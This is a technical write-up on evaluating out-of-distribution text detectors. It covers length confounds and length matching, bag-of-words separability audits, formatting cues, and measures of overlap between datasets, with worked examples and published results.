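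Cutting one text to several lengths gives more direct evidence, because it keeps the source the same. Saghir cut texts to 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens and computed features from a language model's internal activity. Two features, which describe the balance between two components of each layer, correlated with length at 0.63 and 0.71 in absolute value. Saghir's final detector used neither, but other detectors may well use features that also correlate with length.

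A 512-token input limit cuts the longest newsgroup posts to the same length but leaves a 19-word sentence unchanged, so the two are still easy to tell apart by length.

### Length matching

If a detector's score is suspiciously high, one response is to compare only texts of similar length. Saghir does this as follows:

1. Pool the token counts of the ID and OOD test texts, and divide the range into bins that each hold about the same number of texts. With 200 texts on each side there are ten bins. Texts of equal length always go into the same bin.
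2. Skip every bin that contains only ID or only OOD texts.
3. In each remaining bin, draw equal numbers of ID and OOD texts at random.
4. Put the drawn texts together and compute one AUROC over all of them, leaving the detector's scores as they were.
5. Repeat the draw with five random seeds and average the results.

An invented example with 150 texts on each side and three bins shows the effect.

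| Length in tokens | ID texts | OOD texts | Drawn from each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–20 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 41 or more | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Before matching, a rule that uses only a text's length bin has an AUROC of 0.86. After matching, its AUROC is 0.5, because both sets have the same number of texts in every bin. Matching leaves only 70 of the 150 texts on each side. Lengths can still differ a little within a bin, and could differ a lot within the open-ended bin in this example.

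Saghir applied the procedure to four collections of normal and anomalous texts, namely ToxicChat (chatbot messages, with toxic ones as OOD), Jailbreak (prompts, with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards as OOD), HateSpeech (tweets) and Spam (SMS messages). All scores come from the internal states of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. CED-1C compares a text's distance from the ID set with the distances of its nearest ID neighbours. Input-D²H combines the spread of a text's token vectors with how far the most important ones move between layers. Input-TV measures how much the distance from the ID average changes from layer to layer. The trajectory radius is a Mahalanobis distance computed on nine features that summarise such changes. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after matching on the development data.

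| Score | Spam | Jailbreak | ToxicChat | HateSpeech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 / 0.530 | 0.836 / 0.455 | 0.678 / 0.504 | 0.551 / 0.514 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 / 0.828 | 0.839 / 0.626 | 0.566 / 0.520 | 0.561 / 0.573 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.828 / 0.848 | 0.765 / 0.850 | 0.419 / 0.420 | 0.379 / 0.395 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 / 0.805 | 0.300 / 0.533 | 0.311 / 0.411 | 0.395 / 0.415 |

Input-D²H looked strong on Spam and Jailbreak before matching, but matching reduced its AUROC from 0.919 to 0.530 on Spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on Jailbreak. On Spam, it dropped from first of the four to last by a wide margin.

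Other scores held up or improved. CED-1C lost only 0.062 on Spam, though it lost much more on Jailbreak. The trajectory radius rose slightly on Spam and by 0.085 on Jailbreak. Input-TV rose from near chance to 0.805 on Spam, which suggests that length had been hiding a useful signal. If a score tends to be lower for longer texts and the OOD texts are longer, length pushes the ranking the wrong way until matching removes it. So a length difference doesn't inflate every detector's result, and subtracting some fixed amount from all of them would not correct for it. (Some AUROCs stayed below 0.5 after matching, so length was not the only problem.)

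HateSpeech is a check on the method because its ID and OOD tweets had the same average length before matching. None of its scores changed by more than 0.037. In the other three tasks, the average OOD text was between 2.29 and 3.27 times as long as the average ID text before matching, and between 0.96 and 1.03 times as long afterwards. Increasing the number of bins from five to 20 changed the AUROC of the trajectory radius by at most 0.021. In a later test on online comments, Saghir also ran a length-only rule on the matched texts, which is an easy way to confirm that the matching has worked, and got AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.501.

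### Why a fall after matching is not a causal test

Matching changes which texts are counted but not the texts themselves. For the trajectory radius, it kept 91% of the HateSpeech texts, 65% of ToxicChat, 43% of Jailbreak and only 30% of Spam. Spam messages were generally longer than normal ones, so the remaining texts were mostly shorter-than-usual spam and longer-than-usual normal messages. A long personal message may also differ from a short one in subject and tone, and a short spam message may lack the phone numbers and terms and conditions of a long one.

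Input-D²H may therefore have fallen on Spam because it was tracking length, because the texts left after matching are harder to tell apart for some other reason, or both. A causal test would have to change a text's length and keep everything else about it the same. Saghir makes the same point, and uses the comparison to diagnose how sensitive the scores are to length differences and to the make-up of the sample. The four scores also don't share exactly the same matched texts, because the trajectory radius excludes inputs of fewer than six tokens.

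Length matching would work less well on the standard pairs. It is most trustworthy when the two datasets already have similar text lengths, which is when it is least needed. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, very fine matching would keep about 89% of the texts in 20 Newsgroups against IMDB, but only 9% in 20 Newsgroups against SST-2. The remaining texts in the second pair would cluster around 74 words, which is short for a newsgroup post but extremely long for an SST-2 sentence. SST-2 probably has fewer such sentences than the illustration implies, so the real share would be smaller. A matched AUROC on so few unusual texts would be weak evidence about the full datasets.

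### Truncation and length bands

If every text is truncated to at most 20 words, length can't separate those that originally had 20 or more. This is closer to a causal test, since each truncated text is compared with its own full version, but truncation also removes content. A detector whose AUROC falls may have lost a shortcut or the words needed to recognise the subject.

Studies of AI-text detection give some idea of how much text a detector needs. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors on texts cut to 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 words. One detector, which looks for fluctuations in word probabilities, was weak at 30 words, probably because such short texts contain few fluctuations. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), AUROC at 75 tokens was within two percentage points of its value at 150 tokens for every combination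 of model and dataset, but detection with at most 1% false positives took more text. These detectors look for machine authorship, not unfamiliar subjects, so the exact lengths may not apply to out-of-distribution detection.

For 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, the researcher would have to truncate texts to around 20 words, far below these lengths. Little of a newsgroup post would remain except the header, if the copy has one. The researcher would also have to truncate the ID training texts and refit the detector, because a detector trained on complete posts might score the ID test posts as anomalous just because they were shortened.

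Adding text can also equalise lengths. Arora and colleagues appended between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia text for the ID set and online comments for the OOD set. The more text they added, the better perplexity separated the two sets. Both sets received the same amount of added text, so length offered no shortcut, and the improvement came from more evidence of the difference in background.

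A third option is to report results by length band, such as 1–20, 21–50 and 51–100 words, with the number of ID and OOD texts in each. This keeps every text and shows at which lengths a detector works. For 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, almost all the texts in most bands would come from one dataset, and the counts would show this. But an AUROC from a band with only five texts from one dataset is unreliable, and results within bands don't show how the detector ranks a long text against a short one.

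Length bands are especially useful for checking thresholds. Janga and Zhan set a threshold at which a detector of AI writing would wrongly flag 5% of 200-token human passages, then applied it to 10-token human passages. The share flagged rose to 29.4% with Binoculars, a score that compares the perplexities of two models, but fell to 1.0% with log-likelihood per token.

The explanation lies in the averaging. If the typical score doesn't change with length, the scores of short texts still scatter more widely, and more of them cross a fixed threshold. For a threshold with false-positive rate $\alpha$ at length $n_0$, the expected rate at length $n$ is

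$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point below which a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For 5% at 200 tokens this predicts 36% at 10 tokens, somewhat more than Binoculars showed. Log-likelihood goes the other way because human text gets a much lower average at short lengths, which moves it away from the threshold. An OOD detector with one threshold for all lengths could likewise flag 5% of ID texts overall and a far larger share of the short ones.

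Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average share of human passages flagged to between 4.9% and 5.0% for all three detectors at all six lengths tested. With a single threshold for the whole range from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. Even at the same length, rates differed widely between sources. At 50 tokens, the same log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from a news dataset.

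## How well do vocabulary and formatting alone separate them?

Newsgroup posts and film reviews of equal length still differ in their words and layout. A researcher can measure how well these differences separate the two datasets by training a very simple classifier on texts from both. If word frequencies are enough to tell the datasets apart, a detector could score well on the pair without using the meaning of the sentences.

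### How a bag-of-words audit works

A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a text. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst give the example "i hate the actor i love the movie". Swapping "hate" and "love" reverses both opinions but leaves every count unchanged. Even so, word counts often reveal a text's genre and its author's style.

The audit has five steps:

1. Label each text as ID or OOD according to its dataset.
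2. Assign 80% of the texts at random to a training portion and set the rest aside.
3. Count how often each word of the training vocabulary occurs in each text.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training portion. This gives every word a weight, which is positive if the word points to the OOD set and negative if it points to the ID set.
5. Apply the weights to the remaining 20% and compute the AUROC.

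This audit is supervised because the classifier trains on labelled texts from both sets. A real detector usually has no OOD examples to train on.

If $c_j(x)$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in text $x$, $w_j$ its weight and $b$ a constant, the classifier's probability that the text is OOD is

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x)}}, \qquad z(x) = b + \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x)$$

Suppose IMDB is the ID set and Yelp business reviews are the OOD set. In this invented example, the constant is 0.2, and the word weights are 1.7 for "food", 1.4 for "service", −1.8 for "movie", −0.1 for "the" and 0 for all other words. For "the food was cold and the service was slow", $z$ is 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.7 + 1.4 = 3.1, which gives a probability of 0.96 that the text comes from Yelp. For "the food at the cinema was better than the movie", $z$ is 0.2 − 0.3 + 1.7 − 1.8 = −0.2, and the probability is 0.45.

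Real pairs have thousands of distinct words, many of which occur in only one or two texts. Without some restriction, the fit could put a huge weight on a surname that happens to occur in a single training review. Regularisation discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights to the quantity that the fit minimises:

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of text $i$, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller. Limiting the vocabulary also helps. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) audited tests of whether a language model had trained on a given text. They counted only words that occur in at least 5% of the training documents. Instead of logistic regression, they used a random forest, which combines many small decision trees, and they averaged the results of five runs.

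A classifier that uses raw word counts can also use text length, because the counts add up to the number of words. If every word had a weight of −0.1 and the constant were 5, the classifier would label every text of fewer than 50 words as OOD. To measure vocabulary separately, the researcher has to divide each count by the text's length or first match the two sets on length.

### Results on real dataset pairs

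In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues ran this audit on every pair they tested, training a classifier on 80% of the test data and scoring it on the other 20%. They called the classifier an "oracle" because it learns from OOD texts. The table compares its results with those of their two detectors. FAR95 measures false alarms, so lower is better.

| Pairs | Word counts, AUROC | Word counts, FAR95 | Perplexity, AUROC | Maximum softmax probability, AUROC |
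|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment: SST-2, IMDB, Yelp (6 pairs) | 0.998–1.000 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.779–0.989 | 0.575–0.859 |
| Inference: SNLI, MNLI, RTE (6 pairs) | 0.967–0.998 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.680–0.967 | 0.451–0.787 |
| Genres within MNLI (20 pairs) | 0.927–0.994 | 0.06–0.38 | 0.606–0.927 | 0.453–0.592 |
| DBPedia, split by class | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| IMDB against minimally edited IMDB | 0.775 | 0.69 | 0.535 | 0.637 |
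| News Category, split by class | 0.720 | 0.80 | 0.602 | 0.789 |

All six sentiment pairs are shortcut-separable, although each pairs two datasets made for the same task. The inference pairs are nearly as easy to separate. The MNLI genres differ from these pairs more clearly in FAR95 than in AUROC. With fiction as the ID set and articles from the magazine *Slate* as the OOD set, the AUROC is 0.927, but the classifier wrongly flags 38% of the fiction as OOD when it catches 95% of the articles. A detector therefore has some room to do better than word counting on that pair.

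The genre results also give a rough idea of the audit's precision. Swapping the ID and OOD sets changes nothing for a supervised classifier, so both directions should have the same AUROC. The largest gap among the genres was between *Slate* against fiction, at 0.942, and fiction against *Slate*, at 0.927, probably because the random splits differed.

The two datasets split by class produced very different results. DBPedia contains descriptions of Wikipedia subjects in 14 classes. Arora and colleagues used four classes as the ID set and the other ten as the OOD set. The source and style are largely the same in both sets, but the AUROC is still 0.996, presumably because words such as "village", "album" and "species" are enough to identify the class. Word counts capture topic as well as style, so a near-perfect AUROC doesn't show that the difference between the sets is irrelevant to meaning.

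The AUROC is much lower on News Category (0.720), probably because its texts are short and its classes overlap. The maximum softmax probability did better than word counts on this pair, even without training on OOD texts, so the oracle is not a true upper limit.

Annotators edited IMDB reviews by changing as few words as possible to reverse the sentiment, but word counts still separated the edited reviews from unedited ones with an AUROC of 0.775. The annotators may have favoured certain replacement words, or the reviews selected for editing may have differed from the rest in length or formatting. Arora and colleagues did not test either explanation.

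Some of the other tests use OOD sets made by deliberately adding a cue. One set adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, and another adds "and true is true" five times to every premise. Word counts had AUROCs of 0.999 and 1.000 on these sets, while perplexity had 0.445 and 0.196. Repetition makes text more predictable, so the altered items tended to have lower perplexity than the originals. A cue that a supervised audit can easily detect may therefore be useless to a particular detector.

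### Topic words, style and formatting

The words and marks that separate two datasets fall into three groups, and they have different implications for a benchmark.

**Topic words** name what a text is about, such as "movie" in a film review or "motorcycle" in a newsgroup post. In a test of unfamiliar subjects, the detector should respond partly to these words. A dataset pair that can be separated only by topic words may be too easy, but it is still a relevant test.

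**Function words and register** reflect how a text is written. Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but", and register is the style suited to a situation, such as a phone call or a news report. The telephone conversations in MNLI contain many words like "uh" and "yeah", which are rare in photo captions. These cues are usually background, because a caption and a phone call can be about the same topic.

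**Formatting** covers markup, capital letters, punctuation, line breaks and tokenisation (how text is divided into words). In the GLUE copy of SST-2, "doesn't" appears as "does n't". Such cues often come from the people who prepared the dataset rather than the writers.

Formatting can also turn into vocabulary. Once punctuation is removed, the "Subject:" line of a newsgroup post leaves the ordinary word "subject". In one collection of books, Meeus and colleagues found "didn", "wasn" and "hadn" among the most predictive words. These are fragments of contractions, which were common in one set, while the other had forms such as "did not". A list of the largest weights can therefore help find the source of a high score, but someone has to trace each odd word back to the original texts.

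Changing the text before fitting the classifier gives a more systematic answer. The table shows four versions of an invented review, each keeping different cues. In the last row, `x` stands for a lower-case word, `Xx` for a capitalised word and `XX` for a word in all capitals.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | `The film was dull.<br /><br />But the ending was AWFUL!` |
| Words only | `the film was dull but the ending was awful` |
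| Content words masked | `the _ was _ but the _ was _` |
| Formatting only | `Xx x x x.<br /><br />Xx x x x XX!` |

### Baselines that isolate one kind of cue

The simplest formatting baseline is a logistic regression on a few counts per 100 characters, such as commas, question marks, capital letters, digits and line breaks. A single count, such as question marks for TREC-10 or capital letters for the GLUE copy of SST-2, should work well on some of the standard pairs. Arora and colleagues did not run such a baseline, so there is no measured score to compare with their word-count results.

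*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which of five chatbots had written a response. All five received prompts from the same collection, so differences in subject were small. On the full text, the classifier was 97.1% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the words with "xxx" and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points, accuracy was still 73.1%. For four models that had no chat training and mostly wrote plain text, accuracy from formatting alone was only 38.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

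In the same study, a classifier for the chatbots was still 95.1% accurate after the researchers removed punctuation, markdown and extra spaces, even though formatting alone had reached 73.1%. The cues were redundant, so the classifier could use words when the formatting was missing. Accuracy after removing a cue therefore doesn't show how informative that cue is on its own, and an audit should test both.

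In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) report that a small neural network was 87.4% accurate at telling apart C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web pages used to train language models. When they turned each text into a single block, without line breaks, list markers or extra spaces, accuracy fell to 72.4%. A bag-of-words classifier was 63.5% accurate. These are accuracies on equal numbers of texts from each collection, so they are not directly comparable with AUROCs. If the bag-of-words classifier's scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both collections, 63.5% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.69, which is close to the 0.720 for News Category and far below the results for the sentiment pairs. The two vocabularies are probably so alike because both collections come from the same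 web archive and went through similar filters.

Mansour and Heckel also had a language model rewrite the texts. Accuracy was 83.2% when the prompt asked it to keep the format and structure, and 79.5% when the prompt left this out. It dropped to 66.0% when the prompt discouraged line breaks and lists. They concluded that subtle differences in format mattered more than wording. However, the rewritten texts differed more from the originals with each successive prompt, so some of the final drop may be due to changes in wording.

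The most direct test for function words and register is to mask the content words, keeping a fixed list of perhaps 200 grammatical words and replacing everything else with a placeholder. The chatbot study did not do this, but two of its results suggest that style alone can be very informative. With special characters removed and the words in random order, the classifier was 88.9% accurate. A logistic regression on single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%, and many of its most useful phrases were transitions, such as "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" for Claude. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chatbots. Shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to 39.1%, so letter frequencies were relatively uninformative.

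Another common baseline counts character n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive characters. With $n = 3$, "dull , but" contains the sequence "l ,", while "dull, but" contains "l, ". Character n-grams are therefore good at detecting differences in tokenisation and spacing, which word counts usually miss. But they also capture parts of topic words, such as "mov" from "movie". To isolate formatting, the researcher can apply them to the masked text or keep only sequences that contain punctuation.

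A topic-word baseline keeps only nouns, or only words that aren't on the list of grammatical words. Even if it scores well, style may also help separate the two sets. One way to check is to match the sets on topic and measure how separable they remain. Suh and Chang (2026) did this with three collections of chatbot conversations in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*. They used a language model to sort the conversations by topic and by what the user wanted, then selected subsets with the same mix of categories. The accuracy of a classifier using language-model embeddings fell by only 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, to between 75.4% and 82.9% for the three pairs of collections. The remaining separability may not all come from style, because conversations in a broad category such as "Technology" can still differ in subject.

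Suh and Chang tested individual formatting cues separately on three collections. Some publishers had replaced names or other private details with placeholders, which appeared in 28% of the conversations in one collection and 50% in another. Accuracy was 78.7% with these markers and 72.5% without them, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Converting the text without markers to lower case reduced accuracy by another 0.6 points. A marker that a publisher adds to only one dataset may therefore matter more than an ordinary difference in capitalisation, although lower-casing would probably have a larger effect on a dataset like SST-2.

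### What drives the perfect score on IMDB against Yelp?

IMDB and Yelp both contain reviews by members of the public, yet a classifier using word counts separated them with an AUROC of 1.000 in both directions and a FAR95 of 0. This is probably because IMDB reviews discuss films, while Yelp reviews discuss restaurants and other businesses. That explanation is conjecture, since Arora and colleagues published neither the classifier's weights nor a test with some of the words removed.

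Documentation suggests that formatting could help separate IMDB from Yelp reviews. IMDB reviews contain the HTML tag `<br />`, and RStudio's tutorial *Basic Text Classification* warns that the software's default cleaning strips punctuation but not HTML. This can leave "br" as a word that is very common in IMDB and almost absent elsewhere. Yelp's files represent a line break as a backslash followed by the letter "n", according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face. If a word counter drops the backslash, "The" at the start of a new line becomes "nthe", which would hardly ever occur in IMDB.

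It is unclear whether the audit used these cues. Arora (2021) published the code for the detectors in *ood-text-emnlp*, and that code has no step for removing tags. The repository contains no script for the audit, so the audit's method of splitting text into words and its regularisation strength are unknown.

A short calculation suggests that line-break marks can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a share $q$ of IMDB reviews contains the tag, a share $r$ of Yelp reviews contains the backslash mark, and neither mark occurs in the other dataset. A rule that uses only these marks ranks every ID-OOD pair correctly unless both reviews are unmarked, in which case they tie. Its AUROC is

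$$1 - \frac{(1-q)(1-r)}{2}$$

If 60% of the reviews in each dataset have a formatting mark that identifies the dataset, the marks alone give an AUROC of 0.92. About 97% of the reviews in both datasets would need one for the AUROC to round to 1.000. Many reviews are a single paragraph with no line break, so vocabulary probably accounts for much of the separation.

IMDB and SST-2 are both about films, but the AUROC for separating them is also 1.000, so a perfect score doesn't require a difference in topic. The large difference in length could account for most of the separation, and differences in tags and tokenisation could contribute too.

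Three further audits would help identify what separates IMDB from Yelp. The first would replace both line-break marks with spaces, the second would also mask all content words, and the third would use the formatting-only version of the texts. If the AUROC stayed near 1.000 in the first but fell sharply in the second, topic words would be the likely cause. If it stayed high in all three, the cues would be redundant, and cleaning the markup would not make the pair a harder test.

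### When the audit itself gives a misleading result

A classifier can overfit when there are more distinct words than texts, often separating its training texts perfectly even if the labels are random. Only its score on the remaining texts is informative. That score also becomes too optimistic if the researcher tries many vocabularies and values of $\lambda$ and reports the best result, so these choices should be made on a separate validation portion.

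A useful check is to split one dataset at random, call one half ID and the other OOD, and run the same audit, which should give an AUROC of about 0.5. Meeus and colleagues did this with the published training and test splits of seven text collections and got AUROCs between 0.481 and 0.551. Even when there is no real difference, the AUROC varies by chance. Its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{6n}$ when the test portion has $n$ texts from each set, or 0.03 for 200 texts from each.

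Two real datasets can differ even if the bag-of-words classifier's AUROC on them is near 0.5, because word counts miss differences in word order and most formatting. For C4 and FineWeb, the neural network's accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than the bag-of-words classifier's.

If copies of a text end up in both the training and test portions, the classifier can recognise the copy instead of learning a general difference. Exact duplicates are probably a minor problem in IMDB. *IMDb Reviews Sentiment Analysis*, a personal project page, reports 418 among 50,000 reviews. They can be far more common elsewhere. In *Baszta*, a report on a safety classifier for Polish, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) found that 899 of the 900 items in a public benchmark were also in their training data.

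Partial duplicates are a greater concern in the inference datasets. Annotators wrote several hypotheses for each premise in SNLI and MNLI, so a random split can put the same premise in both portions. This might help explain an odd result in Arora and colleagues' audit. One OOD set consists of MNLI items with a random spelling error in one word of the premise. Most of the misspelled words should be new to the classifier, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.984. The same misspelled premises may have occurred in both portions, or the files may have differed from MNLI in some other way. Keeping all items with the same premise in one portion would test the first explanation.

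Removing duplicates from only one of the two sets can create a new difference between them. Meeus and colleagues examined a benchmark whose creators had removed test texts that overlapped with the training texts. For GitHub code, the AUROC rose from 0.507 before filtering to 0.860 after the strictest filter, because the remaining test texts were unusual. Suh and Chang instead removed duplicates within and across their datasets before training any classifier.

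Class imbalance can produce high scores even when a classifier ignores vocabulary and formatting. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, according to TensorFlow, while the SST-2 validation split that Arora and colleagues used has 872 sentences. On the full splits, a classifier that always answered "IMDB" would be 96.6% accurate. Górski and colleagues found a similar problem with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught. In their Polish benchmark, 97% of the texts were about crime, and flagging every text as crime gave an F1 of 0.910.

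AUROC avoids this problem, since a classifier that gives every text the same score gets 0.5 whatever the class sizes. But the smaller class still limits the precision of the result. RTE has only 277 validation items, so an audit that tests on 20% of them has about 55. A classifier that catches 95% of those misses two or three, and the FAR95 depends heavily on which ones. This is a reason to treat the FAR95 of 0.06 for MNLI against RTE as a rough figure, and to repeat the audit with several random splits.

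## How can the overlap between two text datasets be measured?

A bag-of-words audit measures how well one classifier separates two datasets. Researchers also compare datasets by their vocabularies, word frequencies or the positions of their texts in an embedding space. Some of these measures rise as the datasets become more alike, and others fall. All of them mix differences in meaning with differences in style.

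### Vocabulary overlap

The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words that two datasets share by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|V_A\cap V_B|}{|V_A\cup V_B|}$$

If one dataset uses only the words "the", "was", "film", "plot" and "dull", and the other uses only "the", "was", "food", "service" and "cold", they share two of eight distinct words, so their Jaccard index is 0.25.

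The index ignores frequency, so a word that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. It also depends heavily on sample size, because most distinct words are rare. Suppose a source has 1,000 common words that appear in every sample and 9,000 rare words that each have a 20% chance of appearing. Two samples from this source will share about 1,360 of the 4,240 distinct words they contain between them, which gives an index of only 0.32. In samples about seven times as large, each rare word has an 80% chance of appearing, and the index rises to 0.70.

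Differences in text length cause a related problem. A thousand posts from 20 Newsgroups contain about 289,000 words, while a thousand SST-2 sentences contain about 19,000. If the posts use 20,000 distinct words and the sentences 4,000, the index can't exceed 0.20, even if every word in the sentences also occurs in the posts.

*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-sided alternative, term vocabulary overlap, which is the share of the target dataset's vocabulary that also occurs in the source dataset. In this example, it would be 1.0 with the sentences as the target and 0.20 with the posts as the target.

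To interpret an overlap index, a researcher can compute it on samples with the same number of words from each dataset, then compare it with the index for two samples of that size from a single dataset. In the example with rare words, an index of 0.30 between two datasets would look low on its own but would be almost the same as the 0.32 within one dataset.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence takes word frequencies into account. Let $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ be the shares of all words in each dataset that are the word $w$, and let $M$ be the average of the two distributions. Then

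$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Comparing $P$ with $Q$ directly would give an infinite value if a word occurred only in the first dataset. Comparing each with their average avoids this.

Take a vocabulary of three words, "film", "food" and "the". They make up 40%, 10% and 50% of the words in the first dataset, and 10%, 40% and 50% in the second. The averages are 25%, 25% and 50%. Each sum comes to 0.4 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.139, because "the" contributes nothing, so the JS divergence is also 0.139. The Jaccard index for these datasets is 1.0, since both use all three words. JS divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for datasets with no words in common. (With natural logarithms,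 the maximum is 0.69.)

The value of 0.139 is the average information, in bits, that one randomly drawn word gives about which of the two datasets it came from. A text contains many words, so two datasets with a value this low can still be easy to tell apart. In the example, scoring each text by the number of times "film" occurs minus the number of times "food" occurs gives an AUROC of 0.725 on single words and above 0.99 on texts of 20 independently drawn words.

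In real datasets too, a pair can have a JS divergence well below the maximum and still be easy to separate. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) found an average JS divergence of 0.32 between five genres of MNLI, but the word-count classifier in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* separated MNLI genres with AUROCs of 0.927 or more.

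JS divergence ignores word order, and it treats "film" and "movie" as unrelated words. It also pools all the texts in a dataset. If half the texts in one dataset are only about films and half only about food, while every text in another dataset is about both, the two datasets can have the same word frequencies and a divergence of 0.

Preprocessing determines which differences the measure can detect. Kashyap et al. and Calderon et al. both removed very common words such as "the" and kept only the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. This limits noise from rare words but also removes many function words that reveal style. Layout affects the result only if the researcher counts punctuation and markup as words.

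### Classifier error and the proxy A-distance

The proxy A-distance (PAD) is based on the error rate $\varepsilon$ of a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart:

$$\mathrm{PAD}=2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

A classifier error rate of 2% gives a distance of 1.92, and a rate of 40% gives 0.40. A classifier that guesses gives about 0, and one that separates the datasets perfectly gives 2. Kashyap and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, so their scale ends at 1, and readers have to check which version a paper uses before comparing values.

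The error rate must give both datasets equal weight. Without this weighting, a classifier that always answered "IMDB" on the full splits of IMDB and SST-2 would have a PAD of 1.86. It gets every IMDB review right and every SST-2 sentence wrong, so its balanced error rate is 50% and the correct PAD is 0.

PAD also depends on the classifier. For C4 and FineWeb, the accuracy of Mansour and Heckel's neural network corresponds to a PAD of 1.50, while the accuracy of their bag-of-words classifier corresponds to only 0.54. A low PAD may therefore mean only that the classifier missed a difference. PAD also cannot rank pairs that the classifier separates perfectly, since they all have a value of 2.

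**Total variation distance** explains what PAD is estimating. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Here $x$ can be a whole text rather than a word. When both datasets have equal weight, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. Substituting this into the formula for PAD gives $2\,\mathrm{TV}$. In the three-word example, with texts of one word each, TV is half of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0, or 0.3. The best rule assigns "film" to the first dataset and "food" to the second, and guesses when the word is "the". It is wrong 35% of the time, so its PAD is 0.60. A real classifier is rarely the best possible, so PAD tends to underestimate $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ and can exceed it only through chance variation in the test set.

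The same error rate can be used in a **classifier two-sample test**, which tests whether the two datasets could have come from the same distribution. If they had, the classifier would on average be right half the time on new texts. Suppose it correctly classifies 120 of 200 test texts, half from each dataset. Its error rate is then 40% and the PAD is 0.40, and the chance of doing at least this well by luck is about 0.3%. With 20 test texts and the same error rate, the chance is 25%, so the result is no real evidence of a difference. An accuracy of 51% on 20,000 texts would be statistically significant, but the PAD, which measures the size of the difference, would be only 0.04.

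### Distances between embeddings

"The film was dull" and "a tedious movie" share no words, so word-based measures show no overlap between them. A language model may give them similar embeddings, so researchers also compare datasets by their embeddings. Two tiny datasets illustrate these measures. Dataset A has the one-number embeddings −1 and 1, and dataset B has −3 and 3.

The **distance between centroids** is the distance between the two datasets' average embeddings, $\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert$. It depends only on the averages, which are both 0 here, so the distance is 0 even though the datasets have no values in common.

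**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares similarities within each dataset with similarities between them. A kernel function $k$ gives each pair of embeddings a similarity, and the averages in the formula run over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(a,a')}+\overline{k(b,b')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b)=\exp(-(a-b)^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.568 within A, 0.500 within B and 0.068 between them, so MMD² is 0.932 and MMD is 0.97. With $\sigma=10$, all the points look similar to one another, and MMD falls to 0.07. An unsuitable width can hide a large difference, so an MMD value has little meaning without the kernel and its width.

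The **Fréchet distance** treats each dataset as a Gaussian cloud and compares the centres and spreads:

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one-number embeddings, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Here the means are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, so $d^2$ is 4 and the distance is 2. The distance reflects only means and covariances. A dataset with one embedding at −2, six at 0 and one at 2 has the same mean and standard deviation as A, so its Fréchet distance from A is 0.

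The Fréchet distance also needs many texts. RoBERTa's base model produces embeddings of 768 numbers, so each covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. RTE's 277 validation items are far too few to estimate them reliably.

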